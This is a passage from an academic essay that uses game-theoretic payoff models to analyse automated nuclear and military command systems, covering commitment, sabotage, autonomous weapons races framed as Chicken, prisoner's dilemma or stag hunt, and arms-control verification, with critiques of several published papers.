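The owner of Schelling's box chooses its odds. A government could build such a box, since programming a computer to generate random numbers is easy. But most of the risk in an automated command system would probably come from its sensors, its software and the way it reacts to the other side's forces. The owner can influence this risk by automating more or less of the system, but can't set it to exactly 10 percent. Powell's later model fits such a system better, since a government might automate to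 fight faster and thereby raise the risk of accidental war.

Automation can also remove some of the risk that human decisions create. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) counts accidents and self-control among the sources of risk in brinkmanship. Automating a decision removes the risk that a leader will lose self-control when making it, though accidents can still happen. Schelling thought that no government could have a firm plan for every contingency, because its decision in a crisis might depend on who was in the room or whether somebody had finished a study. A preset rule replaces some of that uncertainty with a plan, even for situations that its designers misunderstood.

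Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, makes a related objection to game theory. Game theorists treat a strategy as a complete set of instructions that a machine could carry out without understanding them, and Amadae argues that this leaves out judgment. The objection applies well to the models above, in which replacing a leader with a computer makes no difference unless it changes the payoffs, the odds or the available moves. In Kahn's example, a person who realized that the five explosions were an accident could decide not to end the world, but the computer could not.

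Lowering the risk during a crisis is also harder with some machines than with others. In the round-by-round models, either state can end the danger by conceding. The owner of Schelling's box has given up that option, so only the rival can stop it. Nobody can stop Kahn's machine after the fifth explosion. An override would bring an automated system closer to the round-by-round models, but it would also let the defender take the loss of 1 instead of the expected loss of 1.9. A system could instead shut itself down when either side concedes, if its designers could get it to recognize a concession.

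A rival decides whether to challenge based on what it believes the odds of war are, even if the actual odds are different. If a defender runs a 10 percent lottery but the rival believes the figure is 5 percent, the rival expects to gain 0.45 and challenges. Schelling noted that a state can't simply announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that makes both sides less sure they can keep control. In an extreme version of the problem, the Soviet leader in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* installs a doomsday machine before telling anyone about it, and an unauthorized American attack then triggers it, as Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, recounts in an excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW.

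### Johnson's objection and a reply

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, doubts that states could use this kind of risk as a bargaining tool. He accepts that an advertised automatic response could make a threat more credible, but he expects faster decisions, vulnerable networks and disinformation to add dangers that leaders neither understand nor control. An enemy might disable the launch system with a cyberattack or feed it false data that causes a launch. Leaders also tend to overestimate their control over events, so they may not notice how large the risk has become. Johnson concludes that these dangers rule out any likely benefit from brinkmanship.

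The numbers support part of this objection. Suppose a government believes it has installed a 10 percent lottery, but the real chance of war after a challenge is 40 percent. Its expected loss from a challenge is then 4.6 instead of 1.9. If the rival also believes the chance is 10 percent, the extra danger doesn't improve deterrence. An uncertain risk may still have bargaining value, though, since a rival who is unsure of the odds may think they are above 1/11. Johnson acknowledges that his arguments, like Schelling's, are mostly deductive and that there is little empirical evidence on nuclear escalation.

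Johnson also answers his own objection. If the danger comes from outside both governments, a crisis may be less of a test of their resolve, and a government could back down with less damage to its reputation. Suppose the loss from retreating in the one-round game is 0.5 instead of 1. If the rival is still equally likely to quit or stay, the largest risk a state will accept falls from 10 percent to about 7 percent. But retreat may also be easier for the rival, which gives the state more reason to wait. If the chance that the rival quits rises to 75 percent, the state will again accept a risk of a little over 10 percent.

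A government's response also depends on where the danger came from. When two governments face a malfunction that neither controls, both can say they are backing away from a shared danger. But a government that backs down from a black box its rival built and switched on is giving in to the rival's demands, and would find it hard to claim otherwise.

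## Models in which only one side automates

A rival that faces an automated system can yield to it or try to preempt it, disable it or work around it. The simplest model uses the earlier Chicken payoffs and adds a first move, in which the state visibly installs a rule that always stands firm. The rival then does better to yield, which gives it −1 instead of −10 and gives the state 1. The rule eliminates the original game's other equilibrium, in which the state yields and the rival stands firm. The rival could vow to stand firm regardless, but keeping the vow would lower its payoff by 9 and wouldn't change what the system does.

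The side that installs a rule first gains what game theorists call a first-mover advantage, even if the other side has the stronger army or cares more about the dispute.

The rule also avoids an old objection to deterrence theory. According to *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, the classical version assumes that the same players are rational when deterred and irrational when threatening mutual destruction. If one side has automated, only the rival has to be rational during the crisis, because the machine will carry out the threat whether or not doing so is rational.

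### How likely the response must be

Now suppose that if the rival stands firm, the rule starts a war with probability *f*, and otherwise the state backs down. As in Schelling's lottery, the rival's expected payoff from standing firm is 1 − 11*f*. Yielding gives it −1, so it yields only if 1 − 11*f* is below −1, which requires *f* to exceed 2/11, or about 18 percent.

| Chance that the rule fires | Rival's expected payoff from standing firm | Rival's best response | State's expected payoff |
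|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | Stand firm | −1.45 |
| 15% | −0.65 | Stand firm | −2.35 |
| 20% | −1.2 | Yield | 1 |
| 100% | −10 | Yield | 1 |

A rule just short of the threshold is the worst one the state could install. At 15 percent, the state loses 2.35 on average, compared with 0.1 when neither side has a machine and both choose at random. It is therefore safer to set the rule above the threshold by some margin.

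But a large margin does more harm if the rival fails to yield for some other reason, such as missing the warning. A rule that fires 20 percent of the time is better than having no machine as long as the rival fails to yield less than about 29 percent of the time. For a rule that is certain to fire, that limit is 10 percent.

If humans can override the automated response, the state has to program a higher probability of responding. If humans would stop half of the responses, the rule must fire more than 36 percent of the time to have the same effect on the rival. If they would stop four in five, it must fire more than 91 percent of the time, and if they would stop more than nine in eleven, even a rule that always fires is too weak. *Winding Down if Preemption or Escalation Occurs* (Brams and Kilgour, 1987) found a similar pattern in games where a conflict may wind down after it starts. As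 winding down becomes more likely, the threat of retaliation must grow at an increasing rate to keep deterrence stable.

### Why compellence may need a bigger threat

The state needs a chance of war above 1/11 to deter a challenge, but above 2/11 to make the rival yield in Chicken. The difference comes from how much the rival gives up, so it is weak evidence for the common view that compellence is harder than deterrence. A deterred challenger forgoes a gain of 1 and stays at 0, while a rival that yields in Chicken forgoes the same gain and also loses 1. If the rival were only defending something it already had, standing firm successfully would leave it at 0, and it would yield at any chance of war above 1/10, which is barely more than the 1/11 needed for deterrence.

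Other reasons for the difference lie outside these payoffs. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011), which introduces a dataset of 210 such threats, lists several that earlier scholars proposed. Schelling thought compellent threats were less believable because the challenger has to make the first move. An automated rule could reduce this problem, though someone still has to switch it on. Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands. If yielding now means losing another 1 later, the threshold rises from 18 to 27 percent. Robert Art pointed to the humiliation of giving in publicly, which would raise the threshold in the same way.

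Sechser's last explanation is that people hate losses more than they like equal gains. War is a loss too, so if every loss counts double, the threshold falls to about 14 percent for compellence and about 5 percent for deterrence. Both become easier, but compellence then needs nearly three times the risk that deterrence does.

The two sides may also disagree about which kind of threat the machine is making. Sechser describes a dispute among scholars over American threats against China in the 1950s. Americans saw the threats as protecting Taiwan, but Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that Beijing saw them as forcing China to accept an unnatural division of the country. Sechser classifies such threats by whether they demand a material change, which is sensible for a dataset but doesn't show what the rival thinks it is losing. A state might install a rule with a 15 percent chance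 of war, believing that is more than enough to deter its rival, when the rival would rather take the chance than accept what it sees as a loss.

### The rival's other options

A rival that learns about the system early may act before the state switches it on. If the rival expects to end up with −1 once the rule is active, it does better to act now as long as the chance of war is below 2/11, which is also the state's own threshold. If the rule only protects the status quo, the rival can wait and keep its 0, so it will act early only if the chance of war is below 1/11. A long public installation period is therefore most dangerous when the state will use the finished system to make demands.

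A rival that moves early may also change the state's task from keeping the rival out to dislodging it. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed island, called Imia in Greek and Kardak in Turkish, and warning each other to drop their claims. Sechser classes these warnings as deterrent because each side had already taken what it wanted. A state facing such a rival may have built a machine designed only to keep the rival out.

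A rival can press just below the machine's trigger if it knows where the trigger is and can divide what it wants into smaller pieces. If the rule fires when the rival occupies half of a disputed territory, the rival can take 49 percent without setting it off. If the rule measures each advance from yesterday's position, the rival can eventually take everything through small daily advances. A lower trigger leaves less room for this, but it also makes the machine more likely to start a war over a patrol that strays by mistake.

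The state could instead make the chance of war grow with the size of the encroachment. *Optimal Threats* (Brams and Kilgour, 1987) similarly treats aggression as a matter of degree. In its game, which is based on Chicken, each player chooses how far to preempt, and the less preemptive one can retaliate. With the payoffs used here, a rule that carries a 10 percent chance of war for taking everything, and a proportionate chance for taking less, leaves the encroaching side worse off on average however much it takes. This removes the safe zone below the trigger, but the state must be willing to run a 0.5 percent risk of nuclear war over 5 percent of the territory.

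**Disabling the system.** Suppose the rival attacks the machine or its communications, wins the dispute if the attack succeeds, and ends up in a war if it fails. If the attack succeeds with probability *d*, the rival's expected payoff is *d* − 10(1 − *d*), or 11*d* − 10. Attacking is better than yielding only if *d* exceeds 9/11, or about 82 percent. A rival that could otherwise keep the status quo would need a success rate above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

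These high thresholds depend on failure leading to war. If the rival can try to disable the system, fail, and still yield safely, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. The state therefore has a reason to program the machine to treat interference as an attack, but then a power cut might trigger the same response and start a war.

The rival can also weaken the response after launch. If a missile defense cut the rival's loss in war from 10 to 5, the rival would yield only when the rule's chance of firing reached 33 percent, up from 18 percent. If the rule is certain to fire, a defense makes standing firm worthwhile only if it cuts that loss below 1. Brams's *Is Nuclear Deterrence Rational, and Will Star Wars Help?* compares a deterrence game based on Chicken with a version that limits how far each side can preempt or retaliate.

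**Moving the dispute elsewhere.** If the rule covers only one border, a rival that yields there can try to recover the loss somewhere else. It gains by trying if the chance of war in the new location is below 1/11 for a prize worth 1, or below about 5 percent for a prize worth half as much. The state could extend the rule to more places, as Kahn's criminal code for the Soviet Union did, but every additional offense creates another opportunity for the machine to misread something.

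In a single crisis, a rival has no reason to automate too once it has seen that the state's rule is certain to fire. Automating could help the rival if it installs its machine first, or in disputes that the state's rule doesn't cover.

### A system that secretly doesn't work

A rival that disables a system may also keep quiet about it. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay 2016) examines what happens when one side hacks the other's nuclear command, control and communications before a crisis. Nuclear weapons deter partly because a state can reveal them without making them much less useful. But a hack loses much of its value when the victim finds out and repairs the damage, so the attacker can't reveal its advantage to make the other side back down.

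Both sides then have a reason to stand firm. The attacker knows that it doesn't have to yield, and the victim continues to rely on weapons that may not work. The result depends on whether the hack succeeded, whether the victim noticed, and whether it could repair the damage. Gartzke and Lindsay expect these outcomes in a crisis that resembles Chicken:

| | No successful hack | Successful hack |
|---|---|---|
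| **Target detects nothing** | Deterrence | War |
| **Target detects a hack but can't repair it** | Bluff, or pressure to use weapons before losing them | Coercion, or pressure to use weapons before losing them |
| **Target detects a hack and repairs it** | Spiral of hostility | Spiral of hostility |

A target can "detect" a hack that never happened if its security software raises a false alarm or its adversary fakes signs of a hack to worry it.

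Gartzke and Lindsay think the most dangerous combination is a strong state facing a weaker one, such as the United States facing North Korea. The strong state is more likely to succeed at the hack, and the weak one may not discover it. They cite an alleged American program called CANOPY WING, described in documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained during the Cold War. One of its purported methods was to send Soviet forces false orders in computer-simulated voices. They still think the risk of nuclear war is very small and that hacking raises it only slightly. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Lindsay also emphasizes how hard it is in practice to gain remote access to these systems.

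The argument is mainly about leaders who misjudge their position, but it also applies to an automated rule, with one difference. A rival that has secretly disabled the machine can stand firm without triggering it, so war starts only if a person orders an attack or another system responds. The machine's owner may still enter a crisis it would otherwise have avoided, because it believes the rival must yield.

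*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, formalizes the idea by adding to Chicken uncertainty about whether one or both players can interfere with the other's missiles before launch. *A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game* (Soper, 2019) solves a model of this kind. In this model, conflict becomes more likely when both players have advanced cyber capabilities, whether or not they know about each other's. When only one player has them and both know it, that player stands firm and the situation is more stable. If that player's capabilities are hidden, the advantage can stabilize or destabilize the situation, depending on each player's prior beliefs.

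A state that underestimates the chance of sabotage may make a demand it should avoid. Suppose it can leave a dispute alone, for a payoff of 0, or make a demand backed by its automated system. If the system works, the rival yields and the state gets 1. If the rival has secretly disabled the system, neither side gives way, the two go to war, and the state gets -10. Making the demand is worthwhile only if the chance of sabotage is below 1/11. A state that puts the chance at 5 percent will go ahead, but if the real chance is 30 percent, it should expect to lose 2.3. A state that put the chance above 1/11 would leave the dispute alone. Gartzke and Lindsay likewise think that fear of a hack may make states more careful, but they expect states to underestimate how vulnerable they are.

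### When automation makes war cheaper

Most of the other work on one-sided automation concerns weapons that reduce a state's losses from fighting. Such weapons can make a rival yield, as commitment can, but they do so by making the state prefer war to backing down. If robots cut the state's own loss in a war from 10 to 0.5, it would rather fight than back down and lose 1. The rival, which would still lose 10, can see this and yields. The state keeps all its choices, and an override doesn't weaken the threat because the state's leaders would not want to use it. If the rival unexpectedly stands firm, the state loses only 0.5, whereas a preset rule alone would have committed it to a war in which it lost 10.

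Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, study a challenger that has autonomous weapons and a target that doesn't. The challenger is willing to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds its cost of war. With a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 10, it would fight at a cost of 3 but not at a cost of 8. They conclude that a powerful state can make credible threats against a weak one by deploying fairly cheap weapons, because the target knows that the powerful state's cost of following through would also be low. However, the powerful state may start making threats over issues that were not previously worth a war.

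Sterbenz and Trager reach a different conclusion when the target can still do serious damage. Robots may keep the challenger's soldiers safe, but they don't protect its cities from missiles, and sending a few cheap drones toward a nuclear power does not show that a government would accept a nuclear war. They expect states in this position to keep using costly signals, including putting their own troops in danger. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke 2019) also examines whether war without soldiers at the front would still require human sacrifice.

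A moderate reduction in a state's loss from war can even leave it worse off. If the loss falls from 10 to 5, the state would still rather back down than fight. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, the rival now stands firm 20 percent of the time instead of 10, and the chance of war doubles from 1 to 2 percent. This result is specific to that equilibrium, in which each side's behavior depends on the other's payoffs, and it may not describe a real government.

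RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, models two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting. These effects are not guaranteed, and the dissertation describes each as a marginal incentive for America's competitors to use force. It also finds that, in one scenario, robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention, which is some evidence against the idea that robots make wars popular.

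RAND advises the United States to improve its chance of winning and make mobilization cheaper, rather than concentrate on the economic cost of fighting. One reason to prefer a better chance of winning is that it also lowers the aggressor's, while cheaper fighting affects only what the defender is willing to do.

### Automating the signal instead of the response

A state can also automate how it communicates and leave the decision to fight to humans. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that does not yet know its resolve, meaning how much it values something a challenger might attack. The defender first commits to a rule for choosing a visible, costly action, such as a military exercise, based on its resolve. It then learns its resolve and follows the rule. The challenger sees the rule and the action and decides whether to attack.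 If it attacks, the defender can still fight or back down.

Without such a rule, a resolved defender must spend enough that an unresolved one wouldn't want to imitate it. In one of the paper's examples, where the prize is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one, this takes at least 0.32. With the rule, imitation is impossible and the smallest available expense, 0.1, is enough. A defender that is more likely than not to be resolved does even better by reversing the signal, so that it does nothing if resolved and spends the 0.1 if unresolved. With an 80 percent chance of being resolved, this lowers the average expense from 0.08 to 0.02.

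Sawada and colleagues compare automating the signal with tying one's hands by attaching a penalty to backing down. Tying hands is better for the defender if the penalty can be large enough, but it can cause more wars because it may force an unresolved defender to fight. Suppose a third of challengers will attack no matter what, and half of defenders are resolved. If every defender is bound to fight, war occurs a third of the time. If the defender only automates the signal, war occurs a sixth of the time, because unresolved defenders concede. When the defender can't make the penalty large enough to prevent bluffing, automating the signal is better for it and leads to fewer wars.

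Sawada and colleagues suggest that a law or an algorithm could enforce the rule, and that an automated system might fire ammunition without hurting anyone. The algorithm would have to measure how much a government cares about a dispute, which is difficult even for the government itself. An unresolved government would also be tempted to tamper with the system to hide its lack of resolve. If the challenger suspects tampering, the small expense will no longer convince it, and the defender will have to return to signals that are too expensive to fake.

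## Models in which both sides automate

A rule that always stands firm wins a game of Chicken only if the rival has no such rule. If both states install one, neither can yield, and if neither does, they play ordinary Chicken. With the same payoffs as before, the decision to automate is a game in its own right:

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps human control** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 |
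| **State automates** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This game is also a game of Chicken, because a state that expects its rival to automate does better to keep human control. The company owners' choice of contracts, by contrast, is a prisoner's dilemma.

The option to automate can still hurt both states. Suppose they decide simultaneously and neither can see what the other has installed. In the symmetric equilibrium, each automates with about 11 percent probability. Both automate in about 1.2 percent of crises, and war is certain in those. Where neither automates, the old 1 percent risk remains. The overall chance of war is about 2 percent, twice what it was without the machines, and each side's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2.

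### Rules that wait for an attack

Two unconditional rules collide because neither responds to what the other side does. A conditional rule fires only if its own side is attacked. Two conditional rules can coexist for years without firing, as long as nobody attacks and neither machine malfunctions.

Few published models treat two states automating against each other. The model below is an original illustration, not a result from the literature, and its numbers measure no real system. It makes four assumptions:

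- If neither state automates, they play ordinary Chicken, for −0.1 each.
- If both automate, neither can take anything from the other and the stake stays divided, for 0 each.
- If only one automates, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. It can occupy the disputed ground and leave its machine to treat any attempt at eviction as an attack.
- Each machine starts an accidental war with probability *e*. War costs each side 10, so each machine costs both sides 10*e*, whoever owns it.

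The last assumption is reasonable if an accident looks like an attack. According to a paper in The Forge, an Australian defense publication, automation drives escalation partly because machine errors are hard to tell from deliberate hostile acts.

A state's expected payoffs are then:

- if it alone automates: 1 − 10*e*
- if neither automates: −0.1
- if both automate: −20*e*
- if only its rival automates: −1 − 10*e*

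If the rival keeps human control, a state does better by automating when 1 − 10*e* > −0.1, that is, when *e* < 0.11. If the rival automates, the state does better by automating too when −20*e* > −1 − 10*e*, that is, when *e* < 0.10. Both states prefer mutual automation to mutual human control only when −20*e* > −0.1, that is, when *e* < 0.005.

| Chance of accident per machine | Type of game | Result |
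|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | No conflict of interest | Both automate and both gain |
| 0.5% to 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | Both automate and both lose |
| 10% to 11% | Chicken | Each wants to be the only one to automate |
| Above 11% | No conflict of interest | Both keep human control |

With a 2 percent chance of accident, the payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
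| **State keeps human control** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1.2, 0.8 |
| **State automates** | 0.8, −1.2 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Each state does better by automating, whether or not the other does. If the other state does not automate, automating yields 0.8 instead of −0.1, and if it does, −0.4 instead of −1.2. Both therefore automate and get −0.4, although each would get −0.1 if neither did. War occurs in about 4 percent of crises instead of 1 percent.

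In ordinary Chicken, a state's wins and retreats cancel out on average, so the −0.1 comes entirely from the 1 percent chance of war. Mutual automation is therefore an improvement only if two machines together start fewer wars than two human governments would, which is why the lower limit is 0.5 percent. The upper limit is much higher because a state facing an automated rival gains 1 by automating and counts only its own losses from the extra accidents, not the rival's equal losses.

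A state can't protect itself by building a safer machine. If one state's machine has an accident rate of 0.2 percent and the other's has 5 percent, both states still automate, and each expects to lose 0.52, almost all of it because of the worse machine.

The ranges also depend on how well human leaders handle crises without machines. If leaders could reliably compromise, for a payoff of 0 each, no machine with any chance of an accident could make both sides better off. The prisoner's dilemma would then cover every accident rate up to 10 percent, and the Chicken range would disappear. The case for mutual automation therefore depends on leaders being unable to compromise reliably, as well as on the software having few accidents.

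### What the dilemma depends on

The prisoner's dilemma would also disappear, whatever the accident rate, if a side that automated alone gained 0.05 or less instead of 1.

Some evidence suggests that automation gives an advantage in battle. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* points out that a weapon without a human operator avoids the delay of a communication link and the risk that an enemy will disrupt it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* describes simulated battles, studied by DARPA and the US Army, in which units of soldiers and robots lost to units with less human involvement because people kept intervening. But faster robots win concessions in a crisis only if the rival believes that it would lose a fight or that the machine would start one.

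Mutual automation is also less safe if the two conditional rules define an attack differently. On an unmarked border, both machines may classify the same valley as home territory, and a patrol there could set off either of them. The conditional rules then behave like unconditional ones. If this turns one crisis in ten into a war, it lowers each side's expected payoff from mutual automation by a further 1, and the decision to automate is a game of Chicken at every accident rate up to 11 percent.

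In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyzes a similar choice, whether a company or country should start a process in which AI systems design their own successors when another party could do the same. Participants at an AI safety event had disagreed about whether this was a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer finds that the type of game depends on how large the risk is and on whether one party's risk adds to the other's or overlaps with it.

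The military illustration changes in the same way if both machines would misread the same events. A second machine then adds no new danger, so the accident loss is 10*e* with either one machine or two. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma at accident rates from 1 to 11 percent. Above 11 percent, each state prefers to keep human control if its rival does, but prefers to automate if its rival automates, because the rival's machine has already created the danger. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is best for both sides but each wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. With an accident rate of 15 percent, each state gets −0.1 if neither automates and −1.5 if both do, and either outcome can persist.

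### Published claims of a prisoner's dilemma

Writers on military AI often call the race to automate a prisoner's dilemma, but few defend the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would automate if its rival did, and also if it were sure its rival would not. Most of the evidence concerns only the first condition. For example, the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* reports that the United States, Russia and several other countries each claim they must develop such weapons to stop their adversaries from gaining an advantage. A government would make the same claim in a stag hunt, where it would prefer not to automate if it were sure its rival would not.

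Modern Diplomacy's *The Prisoner's Dilemma of AI Militarism* (2025) argues that all states would be better off limiting autonomous weapons, but that none trusts the others to go first. That problem fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, because distrust is what prevents cooperation in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would take advantage of its rival's restraint even if it were certain of it.

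Brecher, Niemi and Hill (2016), in *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics*, consider two combatants who each choose between full autonomy and human control. Neither likes full autonomy, because people could lose control of the weapons. But fully autonomous weapons decide faster and keep working when an enemy disrupts the network, so each side may accept that risk to avoid a decisive defeat. This explains why a state would automate against an automated rival, but it doesn't show that a state would automate against a rival that had kept human control. An authoritarian state might, because it worries less about the risks.

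Brecher and colleagues also say, mistakenly, that prisoner's dilemmas depend on imperfect information and that players who knew each other's options and knowledge would be much more likely to cooperate. With the 2 percent accident rate above, a state automates even if it knows exactly what its rival will do. Their account fits a stag hunt better. This matters for policy because reassurance can bring about cooperation in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

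*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes a related argument about competition in general, that when all sides improve their weapons, nobody gains much of an advantage and everyone is in more danger. It gives the example of military leaders who accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI weapons. In the illustration, 10 percent is the most that a state facing an automated rival would accept if war is ten times as bad as losing the dispute. If losing control were a hundred times as bad, the limit would be 1 percent. Leaders who accept 10 percent must therefore either consider losing control at most ten times as bad as defeat or underestimate the danger.

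The most explicit prisoner's dilemma is in *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models. In it, a defense minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their deployment. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival limits, followed by both limiting, both accelerating, and limiting alone. This order defines a prisoner's dilemma, but the scenario has it only because the researchers required it. They had GPT-5.1 decide which of six games could fit each entry in a database of AI risks, and told it to "be generous about game fit". They then told it which game to write and how to order the payoffs.

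This is a reasonable way to build a test, but it provides no evidence about real defense ministers. The risks involving several actors fit three of the six games on average, so the same fear about autonomous weapons could also have produced a game of Chicken or a stag hunt. The scenario is also a little inconsistent, because it describes the limits as verifiable but has the minister worry that the rival will accelerate quietly.

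In a 2026 paper for the Centre for Land Warfare Studies, a think tank in New Delhi, Arjun Uppal applies two games to India and China. In the first, each country chooses whether to pre-empt or defend. Each gets 2 if both defend and 1 if both pre-empt. If only one pre-empts, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the countries are choosing whether to attack, not whether to automate. Uppal cites an introductory video lecture on game theory as the source of the outcomes.

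Uppal then adds autonomous weapons. If China attacks and India's machines immediately hit back, both countries get a payoff of 1. A country that attacks a defender now gets 1 instead of 3, but it would get 2 by defending too. If the other country attacks, it gets 1 whether it defends or attacks. Defending is therefore never worse than attacking and sometimes better, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that automation makes escalation the rational choice.

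The second game has the same problem. China can accept the status quo, for a payoff of 0, or threaten India. India can then concede, for −2, or escalate. If India escalates, China can give up, for −2, or go to war, which gives each country −1. China would choose war over giving up, and India would choose war over conceding. China can foresee this, so it should accept the status quo. Uppal nevertheless concludes that both countries escalate by default. Machines might still cause a war through speed or confusion, as Uppal argues elsewhere in the paper, but neither game shows this.

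### Automation that secures retaliation

Two states that automate retaliation might be safer than two that leave it to humans, if automatic retaliation makes an attack pointless. In the usual version of this argument, a leader fears that a surprise attack would destroy his weapons or kill him before he could respond, so when a warning arrives, he is under pressure to launch before he knows whether it is real. A system that could retaliate without him would allow him to wait.

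Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, report that former Soviet officers gave this reason for the Perimeter system. Its purpose, on their account, was to change the calculations of Soviet leaders, not American ones. That would explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret, which makes little sense for a system designed to frighten a rival. (Perimeter reportedly still left the last step to duty officers in a bunker, so it was only partly automatic.)

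To include this benefit in the illustration, let *h* be the chance that a leader under such pressure starts a war by mistake, and suppose that a state removes this risk by automating. All three limits then rise by *h*. If *h* is 2 percent, the accident rate below which both states gain from mutual automation rises from 0.5 percent to 2.5 percent. At an accident rate of 2 percent, each state gets −0.4 if both automate and −0.5 if neither does, so mutual automation now benefits both in a case that was previously a prisoner's dilemma.

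A machine that can only retaliate is even less of a problem, because it creates no dilemma. Suppose it responds to nuclear explosions on its owner's territory and cannot help hold disputed ground. Automating then gives no advantage in the dispute. It adds 10*e* to both sides' losses and removes 10*h* from both, so a state and its rival agree on whether that state should have the machine. The conflict of interest in the illustration comes from using the machine to win disputes.

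The case for stability still depends on *e* being smaller than *h*, and nobody has measured either. It also depends on leaders waiting once they have the machine. If they continue to launch on doubtful warnings, each state faces both risks. A government that builds a machine for retaliation may also later find it useful for threats, which would restore the advantage of automating alone.

Automation elsewhere in the armed forces could have the opposite effect. Horowitz and colleagues note that autonomous systems might help a state find mobile missiles or follow nuclear-armed submarines. That would make its rival less confident that it could retaliate and put the rival under more pressure to launch early. If both states bought these systems along with automatic retaliation, each state's tracking systems could create the fear that the other's automatic retaliation was meant to remove.

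The states with the most to gain from automation may also have the least reliable machines. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that doubt their ability to retaliate to accept more risk from automation, while a country as secure as the United States would probably prefer its existing system. They cite research that found Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm. A government with that priority would set its sensors to react to weaker evidence, which raises *e* for both sides.

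### Repeated crises and verified limits

Two states that meet in many crises may be able to avoid the dilemma. Suppose each keeps human control until the other automates, and then automates permanently. With a 2 percent accident rate, the first state to automate gets 0.8 once and −0.4 in every later crisis, while continued restraint gives it −0.1 each time. Restraint is better if each crisis has at least a 75 percent chance of leading to another. A higher accident rate lowers the required chance because it makes mutual automation a worse punishment. The required chance is about 91 percent if the accident rate is 1 percent, and 40 percent if it is 5 percent.

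The punishment also has to be quick. If the rival needs two crises to build its own machine, the required chance in the 2 percent case rises from 75 to about 87 percent. This gives some support to the recommendation by Brecher and colleagues that the United States develop fully autonomous weapons partly to discourage others from using them. But the ability to automate quickly in response to cheating also lets a state cheat quickly, and Brecher and colleagues expect an arms race.

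Inspection can deter cheating without repeated play. If inspectors discover a secret machine before the crisis, the rival can automate too, and the cheater gets −0.4 instead of 0.8. With a 2 percent accident rate, cheating brings no gain if inspectors catch at least three cheaters in four. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* mentions a proposal to verify a ban through cryptographic proof of accountable human control. Such a proof might show that a person controlled a particular weapon, but the state would also have to show that it had no other weapons and couldn't change the software just before a war.

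Past arms agreements have had mixed results. Brecher and colleagues note that the major powers agreed in the 1930s to restrict submarine warfare, but Germany and the United States abandoned the restrictions once war came. They also credit nuclear arms control treaties with helping the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate. A limit on automation is more like the submarine rules, because a government could break it quickly by changing its orders or software, whereas extra missiles take time to build.

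States could instead agree to make their machines safer. In the 2 percent example, both would gain from automation if they could reduce the accident rate below 0.5 percent. Neither has enough reason to do this alone, since half the benefit goes to the rival. Uppal proposes that India and China build human overrides into a shared system and agree on how to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If each side could recognize the other's accidents in time, fewer of them would lead to war. But a state that attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident, and Uppal expects China to blame its algorithms.

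## Models of what the rival can observe

A machine that is certain to retaliate deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. Suppose a state in Chicken secretly installs a rule that always stands firm. The rival doesn't see the rule, so it still stands firm with probability 0.1, and the state's expected payoff is 1 − 11 × 0.1, or −0.1, the same as without the rule. In the earlier models, the state got a payoff of 1 because the rival saw the rule and yielded.

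Economists reached the same conclusion about managers' contracts: delegation can change outcomes a great deal when contracts are public, but much less when they are secret. For public contracts, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, credit Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) with a partial "folk theorem" for one-shot games played through delegates. A folk theorem shows that a very wide range of outcomes, including cooperative ones, can be equilibria. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts cannot serve as commitments, in the sense that the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with or without them.

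Katz held that this is true only if everyone knows that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent. He thought these conditions would typically fail. When they fail, a contract written only to motivate the agent or to share risk may commit him as a side effect, even though outsiders never read it. Schelling's Norwegian directive may have worked a little like this, since an invader who had never seen it could guess that an army would want such an order to maintain discipline.

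### When the rival sees the delegate but not the instructions

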